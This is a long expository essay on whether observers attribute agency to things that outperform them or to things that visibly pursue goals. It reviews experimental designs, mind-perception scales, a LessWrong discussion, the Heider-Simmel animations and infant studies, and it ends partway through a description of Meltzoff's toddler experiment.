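# Whether people see agency in what outperforms them or in what acts on goals

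## What the question is and how it can be tested

Agency attribution is an observer's judgement that something acts on its own aims. People make this judgement about one another, about most animals, and quite often about robots and computer programs, but they treat a kettle or a rockslide as a mechanism. Philosophers and psychologists have offered several explanations of where people draw the line. These explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because the things people see as agents tend to be capable, purposeful and hard to predict at the same time.

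Suppose a chess program wins its game and a child tries hard but loses hers. If people see agency in whatever outperforms them, a spectator should see more agency in the program, which plays better chess than the spectator could. If people see agency in whatever acts towards a goal, the child's visible effort should count in her favour, and her defeat should not count against her. This comparison cannot test the question, because everyone already knows that a child has a mind, and many people doubt that a program has one. A proper test would use the same player as both the winner and the one who tries hard and loses.

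### Four accounts and their predictions

According to the performance account, people attribute more agency to a thing the better it does compared with them. According to the intention account, they attribute more agency to it the more evidence they have that it pursues a goal, whether or not it succeeds. Both ideas appear in informal talk about other people. *To what degree do you model people as agents?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes among the marks of an "agenty" person both accomplishments that its writer cannot imagine matching and a habit of wanting something, acting on the want and getting it. The second mark includes success as well as pursuit of a goal, which shows how easily the two ideas can be confused.

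Two rival explanations can account for the same judgements. According to the unpredictability account, people see agency where they cannot predict or explain behaviour mechanically. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) connect this with effectance motivation, the wish to master one's surroundings. A person who cannot follow how a gadget works can still make some sense of it by treating it as if it had wants. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites earlier studies in which people who wanted control and predictability saw more mind in God or in other people. According to the harm account, people see agency behind bad outcomes more readily than behind good ones. In one experiment in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), participants were more inclined to believe that an unseen partner in a bargaining game was human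 when the partner's offer was unusually stingy than when it was unusually generous.

The table shows what each account predicts for a thing, depending on whether it pursues a goal and whether it succeeds. Success without a goal means luck, as when a program moves its pieces at random and wins because its opponent runs out of time.

| | Goal pursued, success | Goal pursued, failure | No goal pursued, success | No goal pursued, failure |
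|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance account | High | Low | High | Low |
| Intention account | High | High | Low | Low |
| Unpredictability account | High if the success is surprising | High if the failure is surprising | High if the success is surprising | High if the failure is surprising |
| Harm account | High if the success hurts the observer | High if the failure hurts the observer | High if the success hurts the observer | High if the failure hurts the observer |

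The unpredictability and harm accounts make definite predictions only once we know what the observer expects and what would harm them. If a robot is the observer's opponent in a game, its success harms the observer, so the harm account makes the same prediction as the performance account. If the robot is a household helper, its failures harm the observer, and the harm account predicts the opposite of the performance account. Expectations matter in a similar way, because people are surprised when a robot they expect to fumble succeeds or when a reliable one breaks down. An experimenter therefore has to measure participants' expectations as well as the outcomes they experienced. The experimenter also has to separate harm from surprise, because people may simply not expect bad events. Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen* explains that Carey Morewedge examined that possibility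 in his work on the harm account.

A famous chess game shows how all four factors can occur together. On 10 February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue after it gave up a pawn for no return that he could see. In *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*, Kasparov recalled being stunned, because he thought no computer would make such a move. The machine was outplaying him, the sacrifice looked like part of a long plan, nothing in his experience of computers had prepared him for it, and it led to his defeat. All four accounts predict that he would strongly attribute agency to the machine. He felt reassured when he later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line as far as the recovery of the pawn six moves later. He had still lost, and the machine had still been playing to win, but he could now explain the move mechanically. His reassurance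 fits the unpredictability account best, though one player's recollection is thin evidence. He had also won the match by the time he wrote, and on the performance account that would be a reason for him to think less of the machine.

### The crossed design

A crossed design is an experiment that varies two factors independently so that their effects can come apart. Here the factors are goal pursuit and success. Participants watch the same robot in the four combinations of the table and rate its agency, say from 0 to 100. Write A₁₁ for the average rating when the robot pursues a goal and succeeds, A₁₀ when it pursues a goal and fails, A₀₁ when it succeeds by luck, and A₀₀ when it neither pursues nor achieves anything. Then:

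effect of success = ½[(A₁₁ − A₁₀) + (A₀₁ − A₀₀)]

effect of goal pursuit = ½[(A₁₁ − A₀₁) + (A₁₀ − A₀₀)]

If the four averages were 70, 60, 30 and 20, in that order, success would add 10 points and goal pursuit would add 40. Both accounts would be partly right, but the intention account would explain more.

An experiment that tests only two of the combinations can mislead. Comparing a robot that does its job with one that wanders aimlessly gives A₁₁ − A₀₀, the sum of the two effects (50 points in the example), and more data from that comparison can't separate them. Comparing the failed attempt with the lucky success is much better. Their difference, A₁₀ − A₀₁, equals the effect of goal pursuit minus the effect of success, so its sign shows which effect is larger.

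The four conditions need careful design because success is itself evidence of a goal. Something that reaches the same spot from ten different starting points looks directed towards that spot. The experimenter therefore has to show the goal through something other than the outcome, such as persistence or a correction after an obstacle. Experiments with figures searching a maze do this by showing the whole path, so viewers can see a sensible plan miss the reward or an aimless walk reach it by chance. The underlying quantity is goal-directedness, the degree to which a thing's tendency to bring about a particular result explains its behaviour. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of it.

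### Better than the observer, or just better?

The performance account concerns how well a thing performs compared with the observer. Many obvious experiments on robots would not test this. For example, one group might see a robot sort nine blocks out of ten correctly while another group sees it sort three. People in both groups could sort all ten themselves, so the robot outperforms neither group. If the first group rated the robot higher on agency, that would show that competence matters, but not whether outperforming the observer does.

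Testing that requires holding the machine's results fixed while varying the observer's. For example, a robot could always score seven out of ten on a hard puzzle, while participants get versions on which they score four or nine. The performance account predicts that those who score four will attribute more agency to the robot. Research on human rivals has instead compared the loser with a bystander. Locke, in *Interpersonal Moderators of the Effects of Upward Comparisons on Ability Judgments*, describes a 1997 experiment by Alicke and colleagues in which a confederate of the experimenters outscored participants on a test of perceptual intelligence. The participants rated the confederate's ability higher than observers did. Both groups judged the same performance, so the absolute result cannot explain the gap. Alicke and colleagues called this the genius effect and thought that it protects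 self-esteem, since losing to a genius is no disgrace. Lassiter and Munhall (2001), in *The Genius Effect*, disagreed. They thought it happens because people judge others by comparison with themselves, not because they want to feel better.

Whichever is right, the effect has limits. In later work that Locke describes, people who lost in a field where they thought themselves untalented rated the winner lower than observers did. In Locke's own study, 131 undergraduates each recorded ten occasions on which somebody outdid them. In 18.9 per cent of the records, they still ranked their own ability above the other person's, and these cases were associated with dislike and rivalry. So an experimenter who arranges for a participant to lose cannot assume that the participant will consider the winner more able. All of these studies measured judgements of ability, and a person can regard a winner as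 brilliant without seeing any more purpose in what the winner does.

### The intentional stance

The intention account owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves, which he called stances. From the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which for a computer is possible only in principle. From the design stance, one assumes that the program runs as written and traces its instructions. From the intentional stance, one credits the machine with goals, such as checkmate, and with information about the position, assumes that it is rational, and works out its best move given those goals and that information. Taking the intentional stance therefore means predicting what something will do by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. The method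 works equally well for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

Dennett's conditions for using the intentional stance are broader than the intention account. He wrote that the stance is useful when one has reason to assume optimal design and doubts that prediction from the physical or design stance is practical. The first condition concerns competence and the second concerns unpredictability. However, Dennett was explaining when the stance works as a way to predict behavior, and a person might see a thing as an agent even when the stance works badly.

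A single failure need not do much to weaken the intentional stance. Dennett observed that when someone's behaviour contradicts a prediction, people first suppose that he did not hear or did not know, and only later question his rationality. A failed attempt stays intelligible as long as it makes sense given what the thing seems to know. Constant blundering is different, because if a thing might do anything regardless of what it wants, an observer can't use its goals to predict its behaviour. The intention account is therefore most plausible as a claim about reasonable attempts that fail.

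In a contest, an opponent's relative performance and its unpredictability tend to rise together. Dennett admitted that he may mispredict the computer's move if he is not as good as the computer at finding the best one. A weak player facing a strong program can be confident that the program will win but have no idea how. An experiment that varies only who wins will therefore vary both performance and unpredictability.

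### What the rating scales contain

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities, and psychologists usually measure it on two scales. Gray, Gray and Wegner derived the scales in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) from 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, a respondent compared 13 characters, two at a time, on a single question, such as which is more able to feel pain. The characters included a fetus, a frog, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Gray and colleagues grouped the 18 capacities by whether their ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. Experience covers eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, and agency covers the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience.

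Of the seven agency items, planning and self-control come closest to the pursuit of goals. Memory, communication, thought and emotion recognition can each be done well or badly, so rating them already involves judging competence. People might rate a robot higher on the scale because it recalls a visitor's name, without thinking that it wants anything. The scale also reflects differences between very unlike beings, from a fetus to God, and these need not predict how people's ratings of a single robot change when it starts to win.

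Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, argued that the agency scale mixes several things. He asked students about 28 capacities in 16 agents, and the old agency items separated. Planning went with deliberating, choosing and moral capacities; remembering and communicating went with perceiving and knowing. Malle also cites an analysis by Kozak, Marsh and Wegner in which acting on purpose, planning and having goals formed one dimension while memory and thought fell under another. That is close to the division between intention and competence which a test of the two accounts needs. Later researchers cannot simply take over Malle's final questionnaire for the purpose, though. The item list in the HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* (2025) puts "setting goals" and "planning for the future" in a group on social cognition, beside understanding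 other minds. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

The problem is worse in a questionnaire that Trafton and colleagues designed for robots and other characters. Of the 13 scored items in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024), four concern purposes or wants, such as "has goals". Five concern how well the thing would cope in other settings, including whether it could host a dinner party. Showing people a more successful robot could raise the total through those five items alone. If an experimenter reported only the total, the increase would seem to support the performance account, partly because of which items the questionnaire includes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, used a narrower measure of agency for generative AI, with one slider for making plans and working towards goals and another for self-control. Even the wording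 of these sliders is about what systems *can* do, which invites answers about capability.

### Measures that are not interchangeable

Studies of how people see machines also cover intelligence, intention, humanness and causal responsibility, and a result on one may not hold for another.

Success most obviously affects ratings of intelligence. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of an AI translation tool, found that users who rated the output more highly also thought the tool more intelligent (a standardised coefficient of 0.77), and that those who thought it more intelligent credited it with more understanding, anticipation and planning (0.65). These results are consistent with performance leading people to see agency, but don't establish it. Users gave all the ratings together and the study did not vary output quality independently, so a generally favourable impression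 could have raised every rating. Users also did not compete with the tool.

Intention is narrower than agency, since one can ask whether a robot meant to do a particular thing without asking whether it has aims in general. Judgements of humanness, as in the bargaining game, also differ from judgements of agency. A participant may decide that a mean offer came from a person because spite seems human, while believing that a computer partner would also pursue a goal. Causal responsibility requires no aims, since a storm can cause damage. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied how far an AI system set its own goals and means while leaving its effectiveness unchanged. This helps separate intention from performance, but the study was about how much people see the AI as a cause. Moral responsibility seems to follow agency more closely. Across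 the characters in Gray and colleagues' study, deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and at 0.22 with experience.

The phrase "sense of agency" can mislead readers of this literature because it usually refers to a person's feeling of controlling her own actions and their effects. Someone who works beside a very capable robot may feel less in control, but that doesn't show whether she thinks the robot has aims.

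### What triggers the judgement, and whether it is right

All four accounts describe what leads observers to see agency, and observers may be wrong about whether it is there. Kasparov's 1997 rematch with Deep Blue may be an example. One move surprised him so much that he was sure the IBM team had cheated, so he looked for a human intention behind it. According to TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?*, the program may have chosen the move at random because of a fault, in which case there was no plan behind it.

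Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs and desires, since the predictions are the same whatever we call the states we ascribe to it. Others want more than successful prediction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates observable performance from claims about underlying capacities, and suggests that better performance could strengthen the ELIZA effect, the tendency of users to credit a program with understanding because of superficial linguistic cues. This conjecture fits the performance account, and it could be true even if the programs understood nothing. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because the behaviour becomes the criterion for agency and a system may count as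 an agent by its performance. This is a serious objection to a method for detecting agents, but it does not apply to experiments on attribution, which study observers' reliance on outward behaviour.

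## Why some acquaintances seem more like agents than others

People may treat some of their friends more like agents than others, even if they never doubt that all of them have minds. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse who wrote on LessWrong as Swimmer963, described doing this in *To what degree do you model people as agents?* (25 August 2013). The idea came from a joke about solipsism at a LessWrong meetup in Ottawa. Almost everyone there recognised the habit of seeing some people as agents and others as complex systems, but they differed over how often they did it and whether it affected how much a person mattered morally. Dixon-Luinenburg also compared the distinction to the one in games between player characters, who make their own choices, and non-player characters, who follow a script.

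Dixon-Luinenburg's post mixes the performance and intention accounts, and commenters suggested several other possible explanations for her judgements. All of this is testimony from people who chose to discuss the subject on a forum where "agenty" was already a term of praise, and those who recognised the distinction had more reason to join in. Even so, some commenters on *To what degree do you model people as agents?* did not make this distinction. One thought of everybody, including themselves, as a non-player character. Another treated nearly everybody as an agent and found that this helped with reluctant bureaucrats. Dixon-Luinenburg suspected that she used criteria she had not noticed. Reports like these can't show how common a habit is or what causes it, but they can suggest what an experimenter should vary.

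### Three criteria

Dixon-Luinenburg's first criterion was reliability. Some people would drive her to the bike shop at noon if she asked, but she wouldn't go to them just to wail that her bicycle was broken. She trusted her parents to do whatever it took. They would find a solution that surprised her, and if it didn't work they would try something else. A failure can count in someone's favour here, as the intention account predicts, because trying again is evidence of a goal. But she also expected her parents to succeed in the end, so reliability was partly a measure of performance too.

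Dixon-Luinenburg called another criterion intellectual formidability. It covers people whose ideas would never have occurred to her and people who have done what she can't imagine herself doing, such as founding a startup. The criterion depends on how people perform relative to her, so someone who had already founded several companies might not find the same founder formidable. She applied it to bloggers she had never met, so she didn't need to know much about what they wanted. The unpredictability account may also partly explain this criterion, since she mentions ideas that surprise her.

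She used conventional "agentiness" to mean the degree to which someone wants X, does Y and gets X, rather than acting more or less at random and having something happen. A person who wants something, works for it sensibly and doesn't get it fits neither description.

Her use of this criterion is closer to the intention account than her wording suggests. She predicts her brother's behaviour by imagining that she wants what he wants and has his intelligence, knowledge and social support, which works better than going by his past behaviour. In effect, she takes Dennett's intentional stance. With other people, she goes by their past behaviour and barely considers what they say they want. Because she allows for her brother's limitations, she could still find his goals a good guide to his behaviour even if he aimed too high and failed.

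People who meet one criterion don't always meet the others. Dixon-Luinenburg counted a willingness to grow as part of conventional agentiness, but her parents, whom she considered completely reliable, neither expected nor wanted to change their attitudes much over the next twenty years. The bloggers were formidable, but she wouldn't have asked them about her bicycle. One commenter thought these people didn't form a natural group, and that some just cared about her while others did things she found impressive.

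### The roommate and the dishes

Dixon-Luinenburg's hardest case was her roommate. They were best friends and had been through a lot together, which made her want to see the roommate as an agent. But the roommate would say she was going to do the dishes and then not do them. By conventional standards, she was one of the least agenty people Dixon-Luinenburg knew.

The roommate rates low on the performance account because she doesn't manage a task that the observer can do. On this evidence she rates low on the intention account too, because she only announces a goal, and the story doesn't show her starting on the dishes and running into trouble. Since neither account classes her as an agent, the case doesn't help us choose between them. A much better test would be a roommate who filled the sink, found that there was no hot water, boiled a kettle and then broke half the plates, because she would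 rate high only on the intention account.

A commenter wondered whether the roommate was acting on her own values and didn't care about clean dishes. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that the roommate did care, and nagged about them. She found the dirty kitchen so unpleasant that she stayed out of it and didn't cook, and she had more or less said that she would like to be someone who just washed up and got on with life. The reply rules out indifference, but it also shows that she pursued a goal. She consistently and successfully avoided the kitchen, even though that meant not cooking. If an observer takes avoidance as the goal, she counts as an agent under the intention account.

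The intention account therefore needs a rule about which goal counts. Another commenter contrasted a person who says they want a cookie and gets one with a person who says they want a salad and then gets a cookie. Both act to get a cookie, but only the first makes the plan easy for others to see. An experimenter who just tells participants what a robot is trying to do may end up measuring whether its behaviour matches the stated goal.

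Dixon-Luinenburg wrote that she blames people for breaking their word almost in direct proportion to how far she models them as agents. With people she sees as less agent-like, she skips the blame and asks what made the task hard. Yet she regularly got mad at the roommate, whom she had just ranked near the bottom for agency. The harm account can explain this, since the roommate's failure left her with a dirty kitchen. In the comments she offered another explanation, that she gets angry when she has relied on someone and made no fallback plan.

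Blame is a poor substitute for a direct measure of agency because people disagree about how the two are related. For Dixon-Luinenburg, more agency meant more blame. *Why officers vs. enlisted?*, a LessWrong post from October 2013, proposes that armies expect officers to be agenty and enlisted soldiers to carry out defined tasks. One commenter argued that this would lead armies to punish officers less severely for mistakes, because it is hard to name the decision an officer should have made but easy to see that a soldier failed to check a room.

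### Whose tasks get done

Several commenters thought that "agent" was partly a name for people who are useful to the speaker. One defined an agent as someone with surplus executive function, meaning planning ability, willpower and energy that the speaker could draw on. You can give such a person an objective and leave the method to them. The same commenter noticed that most posts about agency seemed to mean "an agent is a person who gets *my* stuff done". On this definition, someone who puts all their energy into a demanding job will look less like an agent to a friend who needs help moving house.

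Another commenter asked whether Dixon-Luinenburg's parents would solve anyone's problem, or only hers. She replied that her best friend, who had a one-year-old, had needed somewhere to live. Dixon-Luinenburg was baffled and hurt when her parents didn't want the friend in her old bedroom, even as a paying tenant. Her parents were presumably no less capable than before, but this time someone else would benefit. Her reliability criterion had therefore been measuring their commitment to her as well as their capacity to pursue a goal.

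A further reply reversed the criterion, so that a person who solves your problem the moment you ask, whether or not it is in their interest, resembles a *non*-player character. This matters for experiments with machines, because a household robot that does whatever its owner asks is both successful and obedient. An experimenter could find out which affects the owner's judgement by having the robot succeed equally often at tasks the owner did and didn't ask for.

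### Status and shared values

One commenter pointed out that all three criteria describe high-status behaviour, and asked whether high status alone could make someone seem agenty. Another objected that being reliable isn't high status, which is fair but doesn't address formidability. Dixon-Luinenburg also admitted elsewhere in the thread that her brain latches on to irrelevant things like impressiveness. The forum's role models may have encouraged this. *The Power of Agency*, an earlier LessWrong post, invites readers to think of Benjamin Franklin, Teddy Roosevelt and Bill Clinton. Such lists leave out people who were just as purposeful but didn't succeed, so readers who learn the word this way will tend to associate agency with success.

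Status and performance usually go together, but an experimenter could separate them by showing all participants the same record of results and telling some that it belonged to a chief executive and others that it belonged to a trainee. If the chief executive seemed more of an agent, relative performance couldn't explain the difference.

The commenter who saw no natural grouping in the examples also found the discussion arrogant, arguing that people explain behaviour by its purposes when they approve of it and by its causes when they disapprove. For example, observers who are sympathetic to Mormonism will more readily see agency in a devout Mormon's two years as a missionary abroad. Most people assume that something other than purpose must explain a smoker's habit, because they can't imagine someone not minding that smoking is unhealthy. The commenter also claimed that mathematicians often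 look down on athletes' agency, although becoming an athlete takes as much purposeful effort as becoming a mathematician. Observers who can't work out a person's goal may conclude that the person doesn't have one.

If this is right, the intention account has to allow for the observer's ability to recognise a goal. The commenter's view also conflicts with the unpredictability account. That account implies that people with unfamiliar values should seem more like agents because they are hard to predict, whereas the commenter expects them to seem less like agents.

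Two people in the thread differed over how much evidence they needed before assuming that a driver's surprising move had a purpose. One said that when another car does something unexpected, they first wonder what the other driver knows that they don't. The other had watched a man cut across two lanes to reach an exit and then dart straight out of it again, and generally put such behaviour down to confusion or bad manners. This person looked for a good reason only when several cars ahead did the same strange thing.

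However, people don't always see more agency in those they approve of. Another commenter suggested that you can learn about a person's politics from whom they blame for bad acts and whom they excuse, since blame implies agency and excuses play it down. The commenter thought this pattern is often the reverse of the person's stated sympathies. Someone might see much more agency in an ally's achievements than in the same ally's crimes. An experiment on shared values would therefore need to include both good and bad acts.

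### Success that nobody foresaw

One of the shortest replies is almost certainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, since another commenter invited him by name to test it. He wrote that when people succeed at something in a way he couldn't have predicted exactly, he has no choice but to model them as an "intelligence", but that this is really rare. Dixon-Luinenburg answered that it wasn't so rare for her and didn't seem to be the main distinction she drew.

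Yudkowsky's condition requires both success and unpredictability. A kettle succeeds predictably, and a leaf in the wind moves unpredictably without achieving anything, so neither forces anyone to posit an intelligence. Suppose an experiment varied success and surprise, and participants rated surprising successes 80 and everything else 30. On average, success and surprise would each appear to add 25 points. In fact, each adds 50 points when the other is present and nothing when it is absent. An experimenter who reported only the averages would miss this and credit both the performance account and the unpredictability account.

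Relative skill comes into it as well. Yudkowsky explained that he mostly has this experience when he watches mathematicians prove things in areas he doesn't know, even when the problem isn't especially difficult for them. Another mathematician in the same field might follow every step. (Some commenters went further and made the observer's inability to predict someone the whole of agency.)

There are two objections to his claim that such surprises are rare. A commenter suspected hindsight, because it is easy to believe afterwards that you would have predicted something. The other objection was that predictability depends on the level of detail. It is easy to predict that a man will try to charm a woman by flattering her and showing off his status, but very hard to draw a flow chart of the conversation in advance, so an observer could foresee his success and still be surprised by how he achieves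 it. Researchers could address both problems by asking participants to write down their predictions beforehand, at a fixed level of detail.

### From one area of life to another

The halo effect is the tendency for a good impression in one respect to spread to others. A LessWrong post of November 2014 on agency in different areas of life warned against it, using the example of a person who handles relationships very deliberately but manages time badly. Observers who know only about the relationships may expect the person to be just as deliberate about everything else.

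Some of this is reasonable. One reply described rating such a person 10 for relationships, guessing 6 for an area the observer hasn't seen, and lowering that to about 3 for time management after the person has turned up late a few times. The guess of 6 is sensible given the limited evidence. It would become a halo effect if the observer kept to it despite the lateness.

People can vary this much. *Why officers vs. enlisted?* mentions workers who call themselves cogs in a machine but set up and lead non-profits outside work, and hard-driving workaholics who are meek at home. Motivation may explain some of the variation. In another LessWrong thread, *Now I appreciate agency*, a commenter worried that people who decide their collaborators aren't agenty enough will leave it there instead of asking whether the collaborators were ever keen on the project.

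A critic of the 2014 post objected that if agency in an area includes skill in that area, it means little more than success. The critic preferred to use the word only for the habit of deliberately trying to improve one's situation, and suggested distinguishing this habit from skill by giving people useful information about an area where they are doing badly. People with the habit would start using the information and get better results, while the others would read all the advice and follow none of it.

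## Moving shapes and failed attempts

When people judge their friends, they already know about their jobs, reputations and loyalties. Moving shapes, such as a cardboard triangle, have none of these, so psychologists have used them to find out how little a viewer needs to see before something looks like an agent. They have also tested infants, who know much less than adults about status or skill. Several of these studies include failed attempts, and those studies provide the strongest evidence that people can see agency without success.

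### Two triangles and a disc

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film about two and a half minutes long by photographing cardboard figures and moving them slightly between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. The large triangle fights the small one and wins, then goes into the rectangle and chases the disc around inside. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the two of them shut the large triangle in. It seems to try to get out but can't open the door. Eventually it gets out, chases the other two twice around the rectangle without catching them and, once they have gone, smashes the walls.

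The experimenters showed this film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what had happened. All but one described the figures as living things, usually people and in two cases birds. The exception wrote about shapes entering a rectangle, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 all reported that the large triangle tried to get out of the house and that it chased the other two figures.

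The locked door is weaker evidence than the chase, because viewers may have inferred what the triangle was trying to do from its later success. It opens the door in the next scene, and viewers wrote their reports after watching the whole film twice. In the chase, the large triangle never catches anybody, but viewers still described its movement as an attempt to do so.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to interpret the figures as people and asked them ten questions, in one of which they said outright that the big triangle had tried to get out. The answers can't show that people see agency unprompted, but they do show how viewers interpreted winning and losing. Five of the 36 called the large triangle strong or forceful, which Heider and Simmel attributed to its victory in the fight. Three called it stupid or something similar, apparently because the others had locked it in. The small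 triangle lost the fight, yet 17 described it as brave, defiant or the like, and 13 as clever or cunning. Almost everyone said the large triangle broke the walls because it was angry that the others had escaped. The outcomes affected what sort of person each figure seemed to be, and a defeat could make a figure seem heroic or furious.

Another 44 women saw the film backwards, again with instructions to see people in it. All but two did, but their stories varied much more. In one, a man escapes from a cell that represents Fate, and in another a prisoner gets away from his executioner. Playing the film backwards changes who hits whom, because the figure that moves first and stops on contact looks like the one that strikes. But the figures still move by themselves, and the door still moves only when a figure is touching it. Heider and Simmel thought this was why every viewer saw the figures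 push the door rather than the door push the figures.

The 1944 experiment didn't include a version of the film in which the same shapes drifted aimlessly, so we can't tell from it which feature of the film made the shapes look like agents. The unpredictability account could also explain the result, since no mechanical cause of the movements was visible. Many later researchers kept using the original film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out, and their results may share its peculiarities. That study introduced 32 new films with various social plots.

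### What makes a movement look aimed

One cue to agency is self-propelled motion. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two displays that differ mainly in this cue. In one, a red circle hits a green circle, which then moves off. In the other, the green circle moves away before the red one reaches it, and viewers can hardly help thinking that red wants to catch green and green wants to escape. Self-propulsion suggests that a thing is alive, but it gives little idea of what the thing wants, and wind-up toys also move by themselves.

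Movement that takes account of obstacles is more informative. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995), infants repeatedly watched a circle approach another figure by jumping over an obstacle between them. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the infants saw the circle either make the same jump, which was now pointless, or go straight to the other figure, which it had never done before. They looked longer at the jump, which suggests they had expected the circle to take the direct path. Infants in a comparison group, who had watched the circle jump when nothing was in its way, showed no such expectation.

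The circle reached the other figure every time in both groups, so success can't explain the difference. The groups differed in whether the jump made sense as a way of getting there. This counts in favour of the intention account, although the experiment measured what infants expected the circle to do, not whether they thought it wanted anything.

Critics of looking-time experiments object that infants look longer at things for reasons other than surprise. They may prefer what is new, or what moves more. A preference for novelty would have worked against this result, because the straight path was the new event. A preference for jumps doesn't explain it either, since the comparison group saw the same two events at the end. Still, the result is hard to interpret, because an infant might expect a thing to take the shortest open route to its usual destination without attributing any mental state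 to it. Gergely and Csibra call this the teleological stance, in which the observer reads the goal from the action and its surroundings without needing to think about anyone's mind.

Chasing combines these cues with another, reaching one end point by different routes, because a pursuer has to correct its course whenever its target moves. People perceive chasing quickly and from infancy, according to Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) in *Dark, Beyond Deep*. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, measured how direct a pursuit has to be before adults notice it. Viewers searched displays of moving discs for a "wolf" following a "sheep". The further the wolf's heading could stray from the direct line to the sheep, the worse viewers were at detecting the chase.

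A little trigonometry shows why this is interesting. Suppose the wolf moves at speed v and picks its heading at random within an angle θ on either side of the direct line. Its average speed towards the sheep is then:

average approach speed = v × sin θ / θ (with θ in radians)

With θ at 30 degrees, the wolf keeps about 95 per cent of its speed towards the sheep, compared with 83 per cent at 60 degrees and 64 per cent at 90 degrees. It can therefore weave a good deal and still make steady progress. Gao and colleagues found that viewers miss some pursuits of this kind, which they compared to stalking. The wolf's path no longer makes its pursuit obvious. People attribute agency when they see evidence of a goal, so they can miss a real goal if the movement shows too little evidence of it.

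This is a problem for the intention account, because efficiency is itself a kind of performance. A wolf that heads straight for the sheep chases better than one that weaves. A supporter of the performance account could therefore say that viewers were responding to competence.

The objection works only against a loose version of the intention account, which treats every sign of competence as irrelevant. The wolf doesn't outperform the viewers, who could steer a disc across a screen at least as well. An efficient path can also end in failure. A test could compare a wolf that always heads straight for the sheep but is too slow to catch it with a disc that drifts about and bumps into the sheep by accident. If viewers see more agency in the slow wolf, they are treating efficiency as evidence of a goal, whether or not the goal is achieved. Heider and Simmel's large triangle is somewhat like the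 slow wolf, since it goes around the house twice without catching the shapes it is chasing.

### Answering back

A response is contingent when it depends on what somebody else has just done. In earlier experiments, 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a faceless object if it had beeped and flashed in response to their own sounds and movements. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, asked whether infants would do the same after watching the object respond to someone else.

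Beier and Carey put a furry brown box on a stage in front of infants aged 12 to 13 months. The box had a rounded front end, a small red light and a buzzer. For a minute, it beeped and flashed while an experimenter sat nearby. The experimenter then moved out of sight, the box beeped and turned 45 degrees to one side, and lamps came on to the left and right. If infants took the turn as a shift of attention, they should look to the same side as the box. Over four such turns, Beier and Carey measured the time infants spent looking to that side minus the time they spent looking to the other.

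The box's beeps were the same in every infant condition, and only the experimenter's behaviour changed. In a final experiment, 89 adults watched a plain green version of the box and then wrote about why it had turned. Beier and Carey counted how many used psychological words such as "looking" or "wanted".

| What happened before the box turned | Infants' extra looking to the box's side (seconds) | Adults using psychological words |
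|---|---|---|
| Experimenter talked and smiled, box beeped back | 2.56 and 2.10 (two experiments) | 11 of 19 |
| Experimenter clapped his hands playfully, box beeped back | 2.05 | not tested |
| Experimenter clapped sticks without looking at the box, box beeped back | 0.07 | not tested |
| Experimenter clapped sticks while watching the box, box beeped back | −0.49 | 2 of 17 |
| Box beeped beside a silent experimenter | −0.20 and −0.40 (two experiments) | 3 of 16 |
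| Experimenter talked, box stayed silent | not tested | 6 of 20 |
| A column of flashing lights replaced the experimenter, box beeped back | not tested | 2 of 17 |

Each group had 25 infants. The conversation result held in both experiments, but the hand-clapping result is less certain because it disappeared when Beier and Carey counted the infants' first looks or number of looks instead of looking time. Still, infants in the stick-clapping conditions behaved much like those who saw the silent experimenter. The box's responses were equally well timed in all the clapping and talking conditions, so responding on cue can't have been enough for infants to see the box as an agent.

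The performance account can't explain these differences, since the box did the same things throughout. The unpredictability account also fits the results poorly. The beeps were hardest to explain when the experimenter sat in silence, but neither infants nor adults were especially inclined to treat the box as an agent in that condition.

Beier and Carey offer two explanations. Infants may have matched what they saw to a familiar routine, such as a chat or a clapping game, in which an agent normally plays the other part. Or they may have seen the beeping as a sensible way to engage the experimenter and inferred an agent from that goal. Only the second explanation supports the intention account, but the box also appears to succeed in its goal, since the experimenter smiles. A study could separate the social goal from social success by having the box beep after every sentence while its listener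 grew bored and turned away.

The adults presumably knew that the box was a machine, so they may have described it as an agent because that felt natural, not because they believed it was one.

### Finishing what an adult could not

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed toddlers something closer to a pure failure. He tested 40 children aged 18 months with five toys made for the study, such as a dumbbell that could be pulled apart and a box that buzzed when someone pressed its button with a stick. One group saw an adult complete the act with each toy three times, and another saw him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He showed no disappointment and said nothing about what he was doing.

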